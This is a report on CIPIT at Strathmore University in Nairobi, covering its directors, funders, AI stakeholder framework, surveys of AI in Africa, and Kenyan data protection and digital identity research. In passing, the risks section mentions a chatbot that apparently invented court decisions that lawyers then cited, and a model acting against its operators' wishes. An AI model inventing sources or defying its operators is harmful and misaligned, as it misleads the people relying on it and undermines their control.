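# CIPIT at Strathmore University: its leaders and its research on AI governance in Africa

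## The centre, its directors and its research leads

The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) is a research centre at Strathmore University, a private university in Nairobi, Kenya. Isaac Rutenberg, a chemist who became a patent lawyer, founded it in 2012, and Melissa Omino, a scholar of intellectual property and trade law, now directs it. Its researchers study how African law and policy deal with technology, and they train students, lawyers and officials in these subjects. In July 2026, CIPIT's team page listed eleven staff besides Rutenberg, seven of whom, including Omino, were researchers.

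Since about 2020, a good part of their work has concerned AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and oversight bodies that direct how people build and use AI. Some of this is law that courts can enforce, such as Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. Much of the rest is soft law, which includes strategies, principles and guidelines that steer conduct but that courts can't enforce, such as Kenya's national AI strategy of 2025. The difference matters for a university centre because researchers can help draft a strategy that never goes before parliament as a bill.

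CIPIT's place within Strathmore has changed. *Dr. Rutenberg*, CIPIT's undated profile of its founder, places the centre at the Strathmore Law School. *Strengthening cyber policy research centres in the Global South* (Rutenberg, Omino and colleagues, 2022), a final report to a Canadian funder, describes it as an independent centre within the university's Research and Innovation Department, "now separate from the Law School". "Independent" seems to mean independent of the Law School, since the centre still belongs to the university.

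According to CIPIT's *Who We Are*, the centre began with intellectual property and later broadened its work to include AI, data governance, cyber law, and digital identity (the systems, often biometric, that states or companies use to establish who someone is).

### From copyright to AI

Before it turned to AI, CIPIT studied elections and internet shutdowns. One older project it describes was a study of how biometric voter registration affected privacy in Kenya's 2017 election. In another, researchers tried to estimate the cost of deliberate internet disruptions in African countries. Because gross domestic product misses the unregulated trade on which many people live, they proposed adding estimates of the shadow economy. Both projects fell outside intellectual property and dealt with how a new technology affects people's rights and livelihoods when the law has not caught up. The centre later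 asked much the same question about AI.

Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, brought CIPIT a copyright question. It had been training translation tools on JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses, and as the project grew it asked CIPIT whether this was lawful. According to Teresa Hackett, who runs the copyright programme at Electronic Information for Libraries, CIPIT found a notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website that expressly ruled out text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text. CIPIT then asked for permission on Masakhane's behalf, without success. Omino said that whether the researchers could have relied on an exception in copyright law depends on the country. Someone in the United States might reasonably invoke fair use, but exceptions elsewhere differ. Copyright law can therefore affect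 which languages get translation software.

The centre's delegation raised the same problem at a conference on research and copyright in South Africa in January 2023. According to CIPIT (2023), its research fellow Chebet Koros argued there that Kenyan law exempts scientific research from copyright but never properly defines the term, so it is unclear whether text mining counts. Omino wanted courts to interpret the existing rules.

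Trade law also led CIPIT to AI. A trade agreement can limit what a country may demand of foreign software companies before its parliament has passed any law on AI, and Omino had long studied such agreements. In June 2021 she and her colleague Angeline Wairegi sat on a panel at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, whose title urged governments to regulate AI before trade negotiators did it for them. CIPIT (2022) lists the panel among 27 events between July 2020 and June 2021. By a count of that list, seven were about AI, including a UNESCO consultation on AI ethics and a World Intellectual Property Organization session on intellectual property and AI. Wairegi also presented a paper on using AI to make one of Kenya's courts more efficient. Most of the other events dealt with data protection, digital identity or rights online, so AI was then one interest among several. In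 April 2026 CIPIT's About page still gave the centre's mission as understanding the law and policy of intellectual property and information technology, and mentioned AI only among the fields of work.

### Rutenberg and Omino

Rutenberg took degrees in chemistry and in mathematics and computer science at the Colorado School of Mines, then a doctorate in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 2005, where he worked on high-performance polymers under the Nobel laureate Robert Grubbs. He then earned a law degree from Santa Clara University. He is licensed to practise law in California and patent law before the United States, Kenyan and African regional patent offices. These details come from Open AIR's *Isaac Rutenberg*, which dates his time as director from 2012 to 2022. Open AIR is an international research network on innovation and intellectual property. Strathmore is one of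 its founding partners, so it is a sympathetic source, though a separate one. Datasphere Initiative's directory entry, *Data Policy Center (Strathmore University)*, also gives 2012 for the centre's launch, but it adds little because its wording plainly follows the centre's own.

He studies how well patent and copyright systems suit African inventors and entrepreneurs, and how they share knowledge. He also studies data protection, AI governance and information controls, such as the blocking of websites. He is an associate professor of ICT policy and innovation, and according to Open AIR he now advises the chief executive of CIFOR-ICRAF, an international research organisation for forestry and agroforestry. He is developing a programme there for scientists and policymakers on the use of AI and other emerging technologies in agroforestry, climate and land management. CIPIT still lists him as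 its founder.

The date of the handover is less clear. Rutenberg stopped being director at some point in 2022, and Omino was Acting Director by the last week of January 2023. CIPIT used that title in its account of the South African conference, as did the organisers in their speaker biographies, *Right to Research in Africa, South Africa 2023* (2023), and in the programme, American University Washington College of Law's *A Right to Research in Africa?* (2023). By April 2025 her profile on the centre's site listed her as Director. The biographies of her that CIPIT, Open AIR and Creative Commons publish don't give the month she took either role, and they mention nobody who acted as director between Rutenberg and her. She most likely followed Rutenberg directly, first as Acting Director, but no source states this.

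Omino's training and career have been in law. Open AIR's *Melissa Omino* lists a first law degree and a doctorate from the University of Fort Hare and a master's from Stellenbosch University, both in South Africa, and a partnership in a Nairobi law firm. She mainly studies the intellectual property clauses that countries of the Global South negotiate in trade agreements. Her research has covered the proposed free trade agreement between the United States and Kenya, and "evergreening", in which drug companies prolong their patent protection through small changes to a medicine. CIPIT's *Dr. Melissa Omino* also lists AI, data protection and digital rights among her fields, and mentions a podcast, *Friendly Troll*, on which she explains research in plain language.

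As director, Melissa Omino sets the direction of CIPIT's research. Creative Commons' *Melissa Omino* says she approaches her work through African and human rights lenses. It also says she led an early project that mapped AI applications across the continent, as a first step towards defining what makes an AI system African and which problems it is meant to solve. Surveys of AI in Africa followed in 2023 and 2025. Creative Commons also mentions her seat on the advisory board of a national AI strategy process, but doesn't name the country.

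### The people who run the AI research

Wairegi led the AI studies in the first years. RegHorizon's *Angeline Wairegi*, an undated speaker biography, describes her as the AI project lead, in charge of all the centre's research under AI4D, a Canadian-backed funding programme. It also lists her as co-director of the Data Governance Policy Centre, a unit inside CIPIT that works on rules for handling data. Like Rutenberg, she trained as a chemist. She has a doctorate in physical chemistry from Utah State University and a master's in food science, and she lectured at two American colleges before moving into policy research.

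Her roles at the centre have ended, though their dates are only partly known. She was speaking publicly about AI for the centre by March 2021, and in January 2023 she was Acting Research Manager and Senior Research Fellow for AI. By September 2025 she was no longer on CIPIT's team page, and she was not on it in July 2026 either. In May 2024 CIPIT advertised for a research manager (*Job Opportunity at Strathmore University*, 2024), which would fit a departure around that time. This is weak evidence, since a centre may well advertise a post that someone already fills on an acting basis.

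CIPIT does not appear to have replaced her. It advertised the research manager's post again, with a deadline of 31 March 2026, and in July its team page listed no research manager or AI lead. The job was broader than running a set of AI studies, as CIPIT wanted someone with a PhD or a master's in law who knew intellectual property, AI policy and ethics, data governance and cyber law.

Florence Ogonjo is the research fellow whose stated field is closest to Wairegi's former one. Her research covers AI policy and governance, data protection and digital rights. She is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya, and in April 2025 she was studying for a master's in public policy at Strathmore. She has been at the centre since at least March 2021, when she represented it at the launch of a UNESCO-backed AI research centre. The following month she joined a meeting with Kenya's Data Commissioner on draft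 data protection regulations. She later worked on the national AI strategy.

The July 2026 team page lists two other research fellows. Koros, also an advocate, leads the work on intellectual property and innovation, including the copyright questions that text and data mining raises. Nelly Rotich works on digital trade, digital rights and data protection, and in April 2025 she headed both the data governance and the cyber law departments. She was then a doctoral candidate at the University of Pretoria, and the team page has since listed her as Dr Rotich. Three research assistants, Joshua Kitili, Josephine Kaaniru and Cynthia Nzuki, support the fellows, down from five in September 2025. With so few people, one resignation can remove most of the centre's experience in a field, and when Wairegi left, the centre lost the scientist who had overseen its AI studies.

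### Who pays, and for what

Creative Commons lists four funding partners for CIPIT: Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Hewlett and Ford foundations in the United States, and Open AIR. IDRC began supporting CIPIT before the centre's dedicated AI work. CIPIT's *Strengthening Cyber Policy Research Centres in the Global South* describes an IDRC project that ran from 2019 to 2021 and was meant to give policy leaders better research on digital questions. The 27 events listed above fall under that grant.

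CIPIT's AI funding came through Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D), which IDRC and Sweden's development agency launched in December 2020 with CAD20 million. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* reports that the programme issued nine calls in its first year and chose its policy partners in open competition, with awards of CAD300,000 to CAD1.2 million each, but it does not state how much CIPIT received. CIPIT became the policy research centre for Eastern Africa, alongside Research ICT Africa for Southern Africa and Niyel, in Senegal, for the French-speaking countries.

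The AI4D project description, *Developing responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, names Rutenberg as the grant's principal investigator and gives the project's aim as getting timely research to policymakers who face decisions on AI. CIPIT was to investigate the benefits, risks and harms of AI in African settings and propose ways to prevent or reduce the harms. It was also to write guidance for policymaking and professional training, and to help officials, technologists and business leaders audit their own processes. The wider hopes were that local and regional governments would adopt responsible AI policies and that African experts would gain a voice in international forums. It is much harder to establish whether a government adopted a policy because of CIPIT than to check the centre's research output against these aims.

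The Swedish-backed phase ended in 2025. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* describes a successor that will again fund regional policy centres, with the British government as partner and more than CAD100 million to spend by 2029. CIPIT opened its East African AI Policy Hub in June 2025, and Creative Commons lists IDRC among the hub's partners. The University of Ottawa's *Unlocking AI's potential* reports that Open AIR's own grant for research on AI and intellectual property comes from the same IDRC programme.

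The two American foundations pay for different things. Hewlett Foundation's *Strathmore University* records $300,000 in August 2022, over 24 months, for the centre's data policy work. This grant was a renewal, and one of several that Hewlett designed to help governments in East and West Africa balance public uses of data against privacy. Ford gives core support, which a centre can usually spend more freely. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* records $300,000 for October 2019 to September 2025, and under the same title the foundation has granted another $200,000, to September 2028. Spread evenly, Ford's support comes to $50,000 a year, rising to about $67,000, compared with Hewlett's $150,000 a year for data policy alone.

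Reliance on foreign grants can shape a research agenda without anyone changing the findings, and there are signs of this at CIPIT. When CIPIT (2020) advertised for a fellow in its new data governance unit, it said that the research would follow university policy and "the funder requirements". Wairegi's job as AI lead consisted of the studies under AI4D, so for some years the AI programme and the grant were nearly the same thing. The agenda also repeats much of the funder's wording. IDRC defines responsible AI as safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable, and the agenda it funded at CIPIT seeks AI that is ethical, rights-based, inclusive and sustainable. The grant's general objective is to support the adoption of responsible AI, which leaves less room for a researcher who suspects that a particular ministry should not adopt it at all.

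However, AI4D did not create the centre's interest in AI. Before the programme began, its staff had attended the UNESCO consultation on AI ethics in August 2020 and presented at the session on intellectual property and AI that November, although IDRC was paying for cyber policy work at the time. The grant's themes were also broad enough to allow critical work, since one of them was to understand and address differences of power. No funder's record suggests interference with results. The more ordinary risk is that questions without a sponsor go unstudied and that senior staff spend their time on the next application. For example, the research manager CIPIT sought in 2026 was to look for grants, prepare donor reports and arrange meetings with donors.

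CIPIT states in *Who We Are* that it sustains its operations through collaborative research projects with diverse partner organisations. It does not explain there how it chooses its subjects or what happens when its priorities differ from a partner's.

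## Research on AI in Africa

CIPIT's AI work has often drawn on *AI in Africa*, an early paper in which its researchers Wairegi, Omino and Rutenberg asked who has a stake in an AI system and who should answer for it. They argued that AI will develop differently in Africa because of the continent's geography, cultures and politics, and that it needs an assessment that doesn't rely on "dominant Western voices". The paper appeared in the 2021 issue of the journal *Communication, technologies et développement*. The journal's website gives 20 May 2020 as the date it went online, but the paper's bibliography cites pages retrieved in August and December 2020, so 2021 is the safer date.

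### The stakeholder framework

Wairegi and colleagues start from normative stakeholder theory, a branch of business ethics. According to this theory, a company has duties to everyone its work affects because each of them matters morally, whether or not treating them well is profitable. They treat the whole AI sector as if it were one company.

They sort its stakeholders in two steps, first by distance from the AI system. Primary stakeholders have direct input into the system and feel its effects directly, secondary stakeholders do so indirectly, and tertiary stakeholders have only a slight connection with it. The authors stress that these tiers measure distance, not importance or power.

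The second step sorts groups by the kind of claim they can make. Fair economic opportunity is people's ability to meet their material needs and improve their prospects. Legitimacy and political equality covers obedience to the law and the chance to influence it. Authenticity is the ability of people and communities to maintain their identities and values. Each kind of claim has two roles, so there are six roles across three tiers, or eighteen categories.

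Suppose a company sells an app to which Kenyan maize growers send photographs of diseased leaves, and which replies with advice on treatment. The authors did not work through this case, but their definitions would sort its primary stakeholders like this:

| Claim | Role | Who fills it | In the crop-advice app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair economic opportunity | Capitalist | Those who put in money or labour and expect a share of the gains | Owners, investors and programmers |
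| Fair economic opportunity | Beneficiary | Those who gain or lose money by using the system | Farmers who follow the advice |
| Legitimacy and political equality | Regulator | Those who make the laws and rules | Parliament and the Data Commissioner |
| Legitimacy and political equality | Activist | Those whose political or civil rights are at stake | Farmers as citizens, for instance over the use of data about their land |
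| Authenticity | Authenticator | Those who help build or adopt the system and can hold the company to its stated values | Programmers and field staff |
| Authenticity | Advocate | Those who expect the system to fit local norms | Farming communities that want advice in their own language |

A shop that sells more pesticide because of the app is a secondary beneficiary, a consumer protection agency is a secondary authenticator, and the African Union is a tertiary advocate. The exercise is most useful for showing that the farmer has three roles, since a company that thinks of farmers only as customers would overlook what they can demand as citizens and community members.

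Under the framework, if the app misreads a leaf and a family loses its crop, the owners and programmers are responsible for the economic harm. Parliament and the Data Commissioner are responsible for the rules, or the lack of them, and the consumer agency can press the company on its promises. The authors concede that the framework does not deal with unequal power or conflicting interests, which they would rather settle case by case. An investor may want the app in every county before the next planting, while a farmer wants someone to test it first. The framework includes both of them but gives an official no way to decide between them, which is usually what a regulator has to do.

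The tiers are also hard to apply consistently, so two researchers could easily sort the same app differently. The paper first lists regulatory agencies as secondary stakeholders and later uses them as an example of primary regulators. It classifies customers as primary but Netflix users as tertiary capitalists.

Little in the framework's six roles is specific to Africa. The authors justify the roles by arguing that African cultures prize consensus and would not leave anyone out of a decision, and that companies in developing countries have wider duties. They aimed not to rely on Western voices, but they ranked the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* among their most reliable sources and put major national media in the tier below.

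CIPIT has nevertheless used the framework often. In a study of the gender gap in Africa's AI workforce, the group used it to separate the responsibility of company owners from that of hiring managers. CIPIT's *AI Stakeholder Framework Dashboard* applies it to national AI strategies and data protection laws. In CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, Ogonjo describes the framework as part of that strategy's approach to stakeholders.

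### The 2023 survey

The paper called for an assessment of AI across the continent, and CIPIT has since published two surveys. The first came from the Conference on the State of Artificial Intelligence in Africa 2023. CIPIT released it on 22 May 2023 through its web page *State of AI in Africa* (2023), with a brief for policymakers. Valerie Kutima was the team's research fellow, Ogonjo was one of four research assistants, and Wairegi and Omino guided the work.

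CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report 2023* (2023) has four themes:

- data privacy and surveillance
- innovation, including infrastructure, skills and data
- the use of AI in health, farming, law and the creative industries
- responsible AI, including policies and laws

The team put the number of AI organisations in Africa at more than 2,400. It found that the main gaps were in policy, ethics, skills and organised data. The lack of data makes other problems worse, because people who can't find African datasets import systems trained on foreign data, and these systems may not work properly for African users. Universities lacked the money and staff for AI research, and poor internet connections kept many students from using online teaching tools. The team urged African countries to stop "copying and pasting techniques from the Global North".

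The longest discussion was about surveillance. The team reported that Zimbabwe, Eswatini, Angola and Mozambique had used national security to justify surveillance technology, and that Nigeria had budgeted 2.2 billion naira in 2018 for software to mine social media. However, much of this chapter is a general introduction to privacy, and one example is a Californian statute.

### The 2025 survey

Omino was the principal investigator for the second edition of CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), and Ogonjo was the research fellow. Four research assistants and three interns worked with them, and IDRC again funded the work. CIPIT says on the report's web page that the survey followed discussions at a second conference on the state of AI in Africa.

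The team did desk research, reviewing government publications, national strategies, reports by development organisations, academic work and news coverage. It mapped developments by region, then grouped the rest of its material under four themes similar to those of 2023.

The team reported that more than 140 data centres were operating in Africa, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion project in Kenya that includes a data centre running on geothermal power. But only 37% of Africans were online in 2023, computing was expensive, and Central Africa was short of electricity.

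The pages on skills list many courses, including a master's degree in AI that the University of Nairobi launched in 2024, but give few figures for how many people have qualified. The team cited an African Union estimate that Africa has about 3% of the world's AI talent, and noted Microsoft's plan to train a million South Africans in AI and cybersecurity by 2026.

Many of the practical examples come from farming. In the Kenyan counties of Kiambu and Embu, 1,500 maize and bean farmers upload photographs of their crops to an app, which combines them with satellite images and gives advice on disease and poor soil. Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan company, uses machine learning to decide which smallholders qualify for loans for seed and fertiliser, and the team reported yields about 2.5 times the national average. In health, a Kenyan service called PROMPTS sends text messages to pregnant women and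 new mothers and identifies those whose replies suggest danger. Tanzanian courts are introducing AI to transcribe hearings, and Kenyan film producers are trying it before and after shooting.

The team counted 16 African countries that had national AI strategies and 40 that had data protection laws by February 2025. Kenya's AI strategy was the newest, and no country had yet passed a law on AI. The African Union had adopted a continental strategy in mid-2024 and given technical help to 22 of the 35 countries that wanted it.

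### Kencorpus

One project in the survey is Kencorpus, a collection of Kenyan texts and recordings in Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya. Language software learns from large amounts of text and speech, and most African languages have little of either. Kencorpus contains 4,442 texts, with over 5.6 million words, and 1,152 speech files totaling about 177 hours.

Barack Wanjawa and colleagues, not CIPIT, built the collection. *Kencorpus* (2022) describes three further datasets that they made from it: questions and answers in Swahili, translations of Dholuo and Luhya texts into Swahili, and Dholuo and Luhya texts with words labelled by part of speech. They chose Dholuo and Luhya partly because they could easily reach the areas where people speak them, but they had the resources to cover only three dialects of Luhya.

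CIPIT's team called Kencorpus "instrumental" in advancing Kenya's languages, citing a paper by the people who built it. The team named no translator, chatbot or other tool made with the data. The figures show that the collection exists and how big it is, but not whether a farmer can now get crop advice in Lubukusu, one of the three dialects. Checking that would require trying the software.

### What desk research can show

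The same is true of most projects in the survey. A researcher can use documents to establish that a law is in force, that a strategy contains a certain promise or that a company has announced a data centre, but documents are much weaker evidence that a product works. For several of the farming and health tools, the team's only source was the developer's own website. The yields for Apollo Agriculture come from an article by GSMA, the mobile industry's association, with "insights from" the company. The comparison is also between the company's borrowers and all Kenyan farmers, although farmers who qualify for a loan may have had better land to begin with. A fair test would compare similar farmers with and without the service.

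A desk review probably also makes AI in Africa look more successful than it is, because failed projects often leave no website or press coverage to find. The team described its review as systematic but did not report its search terms or its rule for including projects, so nobody could repeat the review to check it.

Some figures also changed meaning from one document to the next. The 2023 edition put legal technology at about 3% of Africa's legal market, but the 2025 edition gave 3% as AI's share of legal technology, a much smaller amount. The 2023 edition also gave 45% as the share of people in sub-Saharan Africa with mobile phones in 2018, which the 2025 edition repeated as the share with smartphones. The team relied on a May 2022 newspaper article for its statement that African technology companies raise over $2 billion a year "by 2025". These problems don't undermine the survey's broad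 picture, but its numbers need checking against the original sources before anyone quotes them.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The clearest change was in policy. In 2023 the team named Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda as the first African countries with national AI strategies, and in 2025 it counted 16. The number of countries with data protection laws rose to 40, from 33 or 35 (the first edition gives both figures). The main obstacles remained poor connections, expensive computing, too few trained people and too little local data. The two editions don't show whether access improved, because one gives a figure for phones and the other for internet use. Biometric Update's *Report urges Africa to close digital infrastructure gaps as AI adoption grows* mistakenly illustrates the 2025 findings with the finance apps Jumo and Mipango and the chatbot Botter, which are examples from the 2023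 edition.

In 2023 the chapter on data was about protecting people from surveillance and data breaches. By 2025 it covered surveillance only briefly and dealt mostly with who owns African data, where companies and governments store it, and whether it reflects African languages and knowledge. Keeping data within a country's borders can conflict with protecting people from surveillance, because the state's own security services may be able to reach the data more easily.

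The 2023 edition ended with a loose list of needs. The 2025 edition has seven numbered recommendations, nearly all of them for governments:

| Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|
| Put the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework into national law | Member states |
| Pay for open, local datasets | Governments, which should support statistics offices, research institutions and holders of indigenous knowledge |
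| Make AI part of wider development planning | Nobody by name, but in effect governments |
| Build data centres outside the main cities and run them on renewable energy | African countries, with private partners |
| Apply UNESCO's 2021 ethics standards and audit AI in public services | African countries and their regulators |
| Expand AI education | Governments, with grassroots groups |
| Extend affordable broadband, above all in rural areas | Governments |

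The team found that global technology companies, the framework's "primary capitalists", supply much of the money for AI in Africa, but asked them only for partnership. It gave no costs, deadlines or order of priority for its seven recommendations, so a ministry that could afford only one would not know which to choose. The most concrete recommendation is to give national regulators the power to audit AI systems in policing, education and healthcare.

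### The risks that CIPIT studies

The 2025 survey mostly covers harms that AI systems can already cause. The team cited concerns that security forces in Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition, often without a judge's oversight. It argued that large language models misrepresent African cultures because they learn mainly from European and American text. It also warned that AI could widen the gap between towns and the countryside and leave out women and people with disabilities. The survey discusses weak enforcement throughout. Many regulators lack the capacity to apply their countries' data protection laws, and only 16 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its convention on cybersecurity and personal data. The team also described a South African case from January 2025 in which lawyers cited nonexistent court decisions that a chatbot may have invented.

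CIPIT did not discuss how anyone should test or control the most capable AI models. The survey does not cover whether such a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, or what to do if one acted against its operators' wishes. In one sentence of the 2023 edition, the team warned that unregulated AI could lead to "destruction and global decline", but they did not explain how. The audits CIPIT proposed in 2025 come closest, but they would apply to systems already in public use rather than to models before release.

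This gap is understandable in a survey of how Africans build and use AI, since the team treated advanced models largely as something the continent imports. But a country that imports them also depends on whatever testing the foreign developer has done. The team reported that Egypt has put large biomedical language models into its electronic health records to help with diagnosis and treatment planning in public hospitals. It presented this as progress and did not ask who had tested the models before they were used.

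## Research on data protection and control of data

Much of the law that applies to AI systems in Africa is data protection law. Kenya's is the Data Protection Act, which came into force on 25 November 2019. CIPIT was studying the misuse of personal data before Kenya had such a law, and has since examined how lenders and government bodies handle data under the Act.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers any company, public body or individual that processes personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Its text, in Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), defines processing so broadly that collecting, storing, sharing and deleting data all count. Foreign companies must also comply when they process the data of people in Kenya. The main duties are to:

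- have a lawful basis for using the data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation
- tell people, before collecting their data, what it is for and who will receive it
- collect only what the purpose needs, keep it accurate and delete it afterwards
- assess the risks before any high-risk processing
- report a breach to the Data Commissioner within 72 hours if it creates a real risk of harm
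- have adequate safeguards or the person's consent before sending data abroad

The Data Commissioner enforces the Act and keeps a register of the organisations that handle personal data. The President nominates the commissioner for a single six-year term, subject to the National Assembly's approval. The commissioner has ninety days to investigate a complaint, and can order an organisation to change its practices or fine it. The maximum fine is five million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, which is small for a big company. A bank with a turnover of ten billion shillings would pay at most 0.05% of it. People who suffer harm, including distress, can claim compensation separately.

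The Act exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest, but defines neither term. Organisations that rely on the exemption must still process data lawfully, collect no more than they need and keep it secure. The exemption matters for the surveillance technology that CIPIT described in its surveys, since security services are the most likely to rely on the exemption.

### How the Act applies to AI

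The Act never mentions AI, but section 35 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has consented. A lender whose app automatically rejects an applicant because of a credit score could probably rely on the contract exception, but it would still have to tell the applicant in writing that the decision was fully automated. The applicant could then ask the lender to reconsider or to decide again with a person involved.

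The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) interprets these rules. It defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a lender would probably still fall under section 35 if a clerk approved every rejection without reading it. It also advises that consent is not a suitable basis when people must give it to get a service, as loan applicants often must.

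The guidance also applies to building AI systems. A credit score or a prediction about an identifiable person is personal data, even though that person never supplied it. Developers can't assume they may train a model on social media posts just because anyone can read them, and a public hospital can't simply pass its patient records to a company that wants to build a commercial diagnostic tool. If someone is entitled to have their data erased but the developer can't remove it from a trained model, the developer must document why and look for other ways to limit the harm.

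### Campaign texts in the 2017 election

CIPIT's study of biometric voter registration predates the Act. Muthuri, Karanja and colleagues (2018), in *Biometric Technology, Elections, and Privacy*, asked why Kenya had adopted biometrics for its elections and how this affected the privacy and security of personal data. Working with the campaign group Privacy International, they reviewed the law, interviewed the electoral commission, telecoms companies and regulators, and surveyed law students online about campaign texts.

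The survey reached 228 people who had received unsolicited campaign texts. Of these, 99% had never subscribed to a political messaging service, and only 4% had given a politician their number. For 70%, the texts correctly identified where they were registered to vote, and 97% of all respondents had not reported the messages to any authority.

The researchers suspected that the senders had used the voter register. The electoral commission told them that the version it releases on request contains names, electoral areas and partly hidden identity numbers, but no fingerprints. It also lacks phone numbers, so the senders would have needed to get those from another database or an unredacted copy. The team found evidence that campaigns had used names and voting locations to target people, but none that they had used biometric data.

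The percentages describe only the surveyed law students who had received such a text, so they can't show how common the texts were among Kenya's 19.6 million registered voters. The study reports that 74% of Kenyans opposed the messages, but that figure refers only to these respondents.

Kenya's telecoms rules already required consent for bulk political messages in 2017, but the country had no general data protection law. The Data Protection Act now covers the use of personal data in voter registration, party recruitment and campaigning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) explains. A campaign that sent the same texts today would need a lawful basis for using each voter's data.

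### Lending apps

By 2019 about 14% of Kenyan adults had taken a digital loan. Lending apps such as Tala and Branch require no collateral and assess borrowers using data from their phones, which can include their contacts, location and mobile money payments. CIPIT's *Privacy & Data Protection Practices of Digital Lending Apps in Kenya* (2021) examined what data the apps collected and how the new Act applied to them. Researchers checked which permissions several popular apps requested and which outside servers the apps connected to.

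Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) reports that the study found most of the lending apps collected far more data than they needed and were not open about it. The website Money in Africa reported that the researchers also linked the apps to tracking and advertising software. Such software can allow an app to pass data to other companies, but its presence doesn't prove that anyone sold the data.

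CIPIT's *Report Launch* explains that no financial regulator directly supervised these lenders at the time, because the banking and microfinance laws did not classify them as financial institutions. In one example from the study, the Central Bank barred digital lenders from the credit reference system in April 2020 so that poor people would not lose access to affordable loans during the pandemic. The lenders responded by cutting credit limits, even for customers who had always repaid on time, and those customers had no authority to complain to directly.

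Kenya approved a law to regulate digital lenders in December 2021. The Standard's *‘Silicon Savannah’ targets loan apps abusing user data* reports that the Data Commissioner was already investigating complaints about them by then. In December 2024, Global Voices was still describing apps that used borrowers' private data to humiliate them over debts. In its 2026 guidance, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner used a lender that collects contact lists and social media activity as its example of excessive collection.

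### Digital identity

CIPIT has also studied Huduma Namba, a scheme to combine the state's identity documents in one digital system. The Nubian Rights Forum and other opponents challenged it in court, arguing that it would shut out people whom the state had long denied birth certificates and identity cards, and that Kenya had no adequate law to protect the data. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act during the case, and CIPIT described the Act as a lifeline for the scheme.

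The High Court later quashed the decision to issue Huduma cards because the government had not first carried out the risk assessment that section 31 of the Act requires, according to Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan legal organisation. Kenya has since introduced another digital identity, Maisha Namba, which has also met strong criticism. Amnesty International Kenya's *AIK Perception Study Report* found that a lack of public information, particularly in Kiswahili, had added to misconceptions about it.

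In *A Report on the Study of Government Digital Services and Digital ID*, Rotich and Kitili (2025) examined systems in Kenya and Zambia, including Maisha Namba. They asked what kind of governance would close the gaps in regulation and capacity that stop these systems from respecting people's rights. They reviewed laws and earlier research, and surveyed ten civil society groups, ten government bodies and five companies in Kenya. They planned a similar survey in Zambia but got answers only from ten civil society groups, because government bodies were reluctant to share information and companies did not reply.

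They concluded that both countries had data protection laws but enforced them weakly, because the regulators lacked money, technical skill and independence. They also found that neither country's law dealt adequately with services collecting more biometric data than they need, or with secretive data sharing. Members of Kenya's Nubian community, refugees, women and rural people often had the most trouble, because of discriminatory vetting, missing documents or unfamiliarity with digital services.

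The Kenyan results draw on all three kinds of organisation, but the Zambian ones come only from civil society, which is likely to be more critical than a ministry. The respondents were also organisations, so the survey recorded the experience of excluded people mostly at second hand. Interviews with people who had tried and failed to get an identity card would be better evidence of how the vetting works.

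Rotich and Kitili also raised the question of data sovereignty, a country's or community's control over data about it, including where the data is stored and who may use it. Both governments have relied on outside funders and suppliers, including the World Bank, Huawei and the Gates Foundation, for their digital services. The Data Protection Act gives Kenya's government one way to respond by letting a minister require certain kinds of processing to take place on servers in Kenya.

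### The Data Governance Policy Centre

The digital identity study came from a project of the Data Governance Policy Centre, the CIPIT unit that Wairegi once co-directed, which is now called the Data Policy and Governance Centre. The unit lists reports on sending data across African borders, cybersecurity in three countries and Kenya's digital divide, as well as briefs on health records. It also wrote a manual for small businesses that advertise directly to customers, with a checklist of what the Act requires, and published sample forms for people who let others use their image.

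The unit's work on automated decisions is its closest to AI governance. It mapped where African organisations use automated decision systems, in fields from farming to public administration, and which countries have rules for them. According to its report (CIPIT, 2024), the right against automated decisions in the laws of South Africa, Ghana and Kenya has exceptions for contracts and legal requirements. Kenya's Act also has an exception for consent, which matters because an app can ask users to consent with a single tap.

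The unit still seems to be active. Its newer web page, CIPIT's *Data Policy & Governance Centre (DPGC)*, describes its research and training in the present tense, and the digital identity report appeared in September 2025. The unit's work continued after the Hewlett grant for data policy ended, and IDRC paid for the digital identity study.

### Who may use African datasets

The Data Protection Act protects individuals, so it offers little protection to a community that shares its language data. If a collection of Dholuo sentences identifies nobody, the Act does not restrict its use, and the creators' control over the collection depends largely on the licence they choose.

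In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) argue that standard open licences are unfair to African communities because they give everyone the same rights. A large foreign company has the computers, staff and money to turn a free dataset into a product quickly, while the people who made the dataset are still applying for grants. Chijioke Okorie is a law professor at the University of Pretoria.

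They illustrate this with a composite story based on their conversations with people in the field between 2019 and 2024. In the story, four African researchers build a dataset covering twenty languages, and their funder releases it under Creative Commons Zero, a licence that waives all rights. A global company uses the dataset to make a translation tool, then charges more than local schools and startups can pay. Because the story is a composite, it shows how the harm could happen but not how often it does.

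More restrictive licences cause a different problem. In another of their stories, two Kenyans who have built a collection of crop photographs consider a licence that bans commercial use and adaptation. The licence would stop a foreign company from selling a product based on the photographs, but it would also stop Kenyan developers from improving the data or building a business on it.

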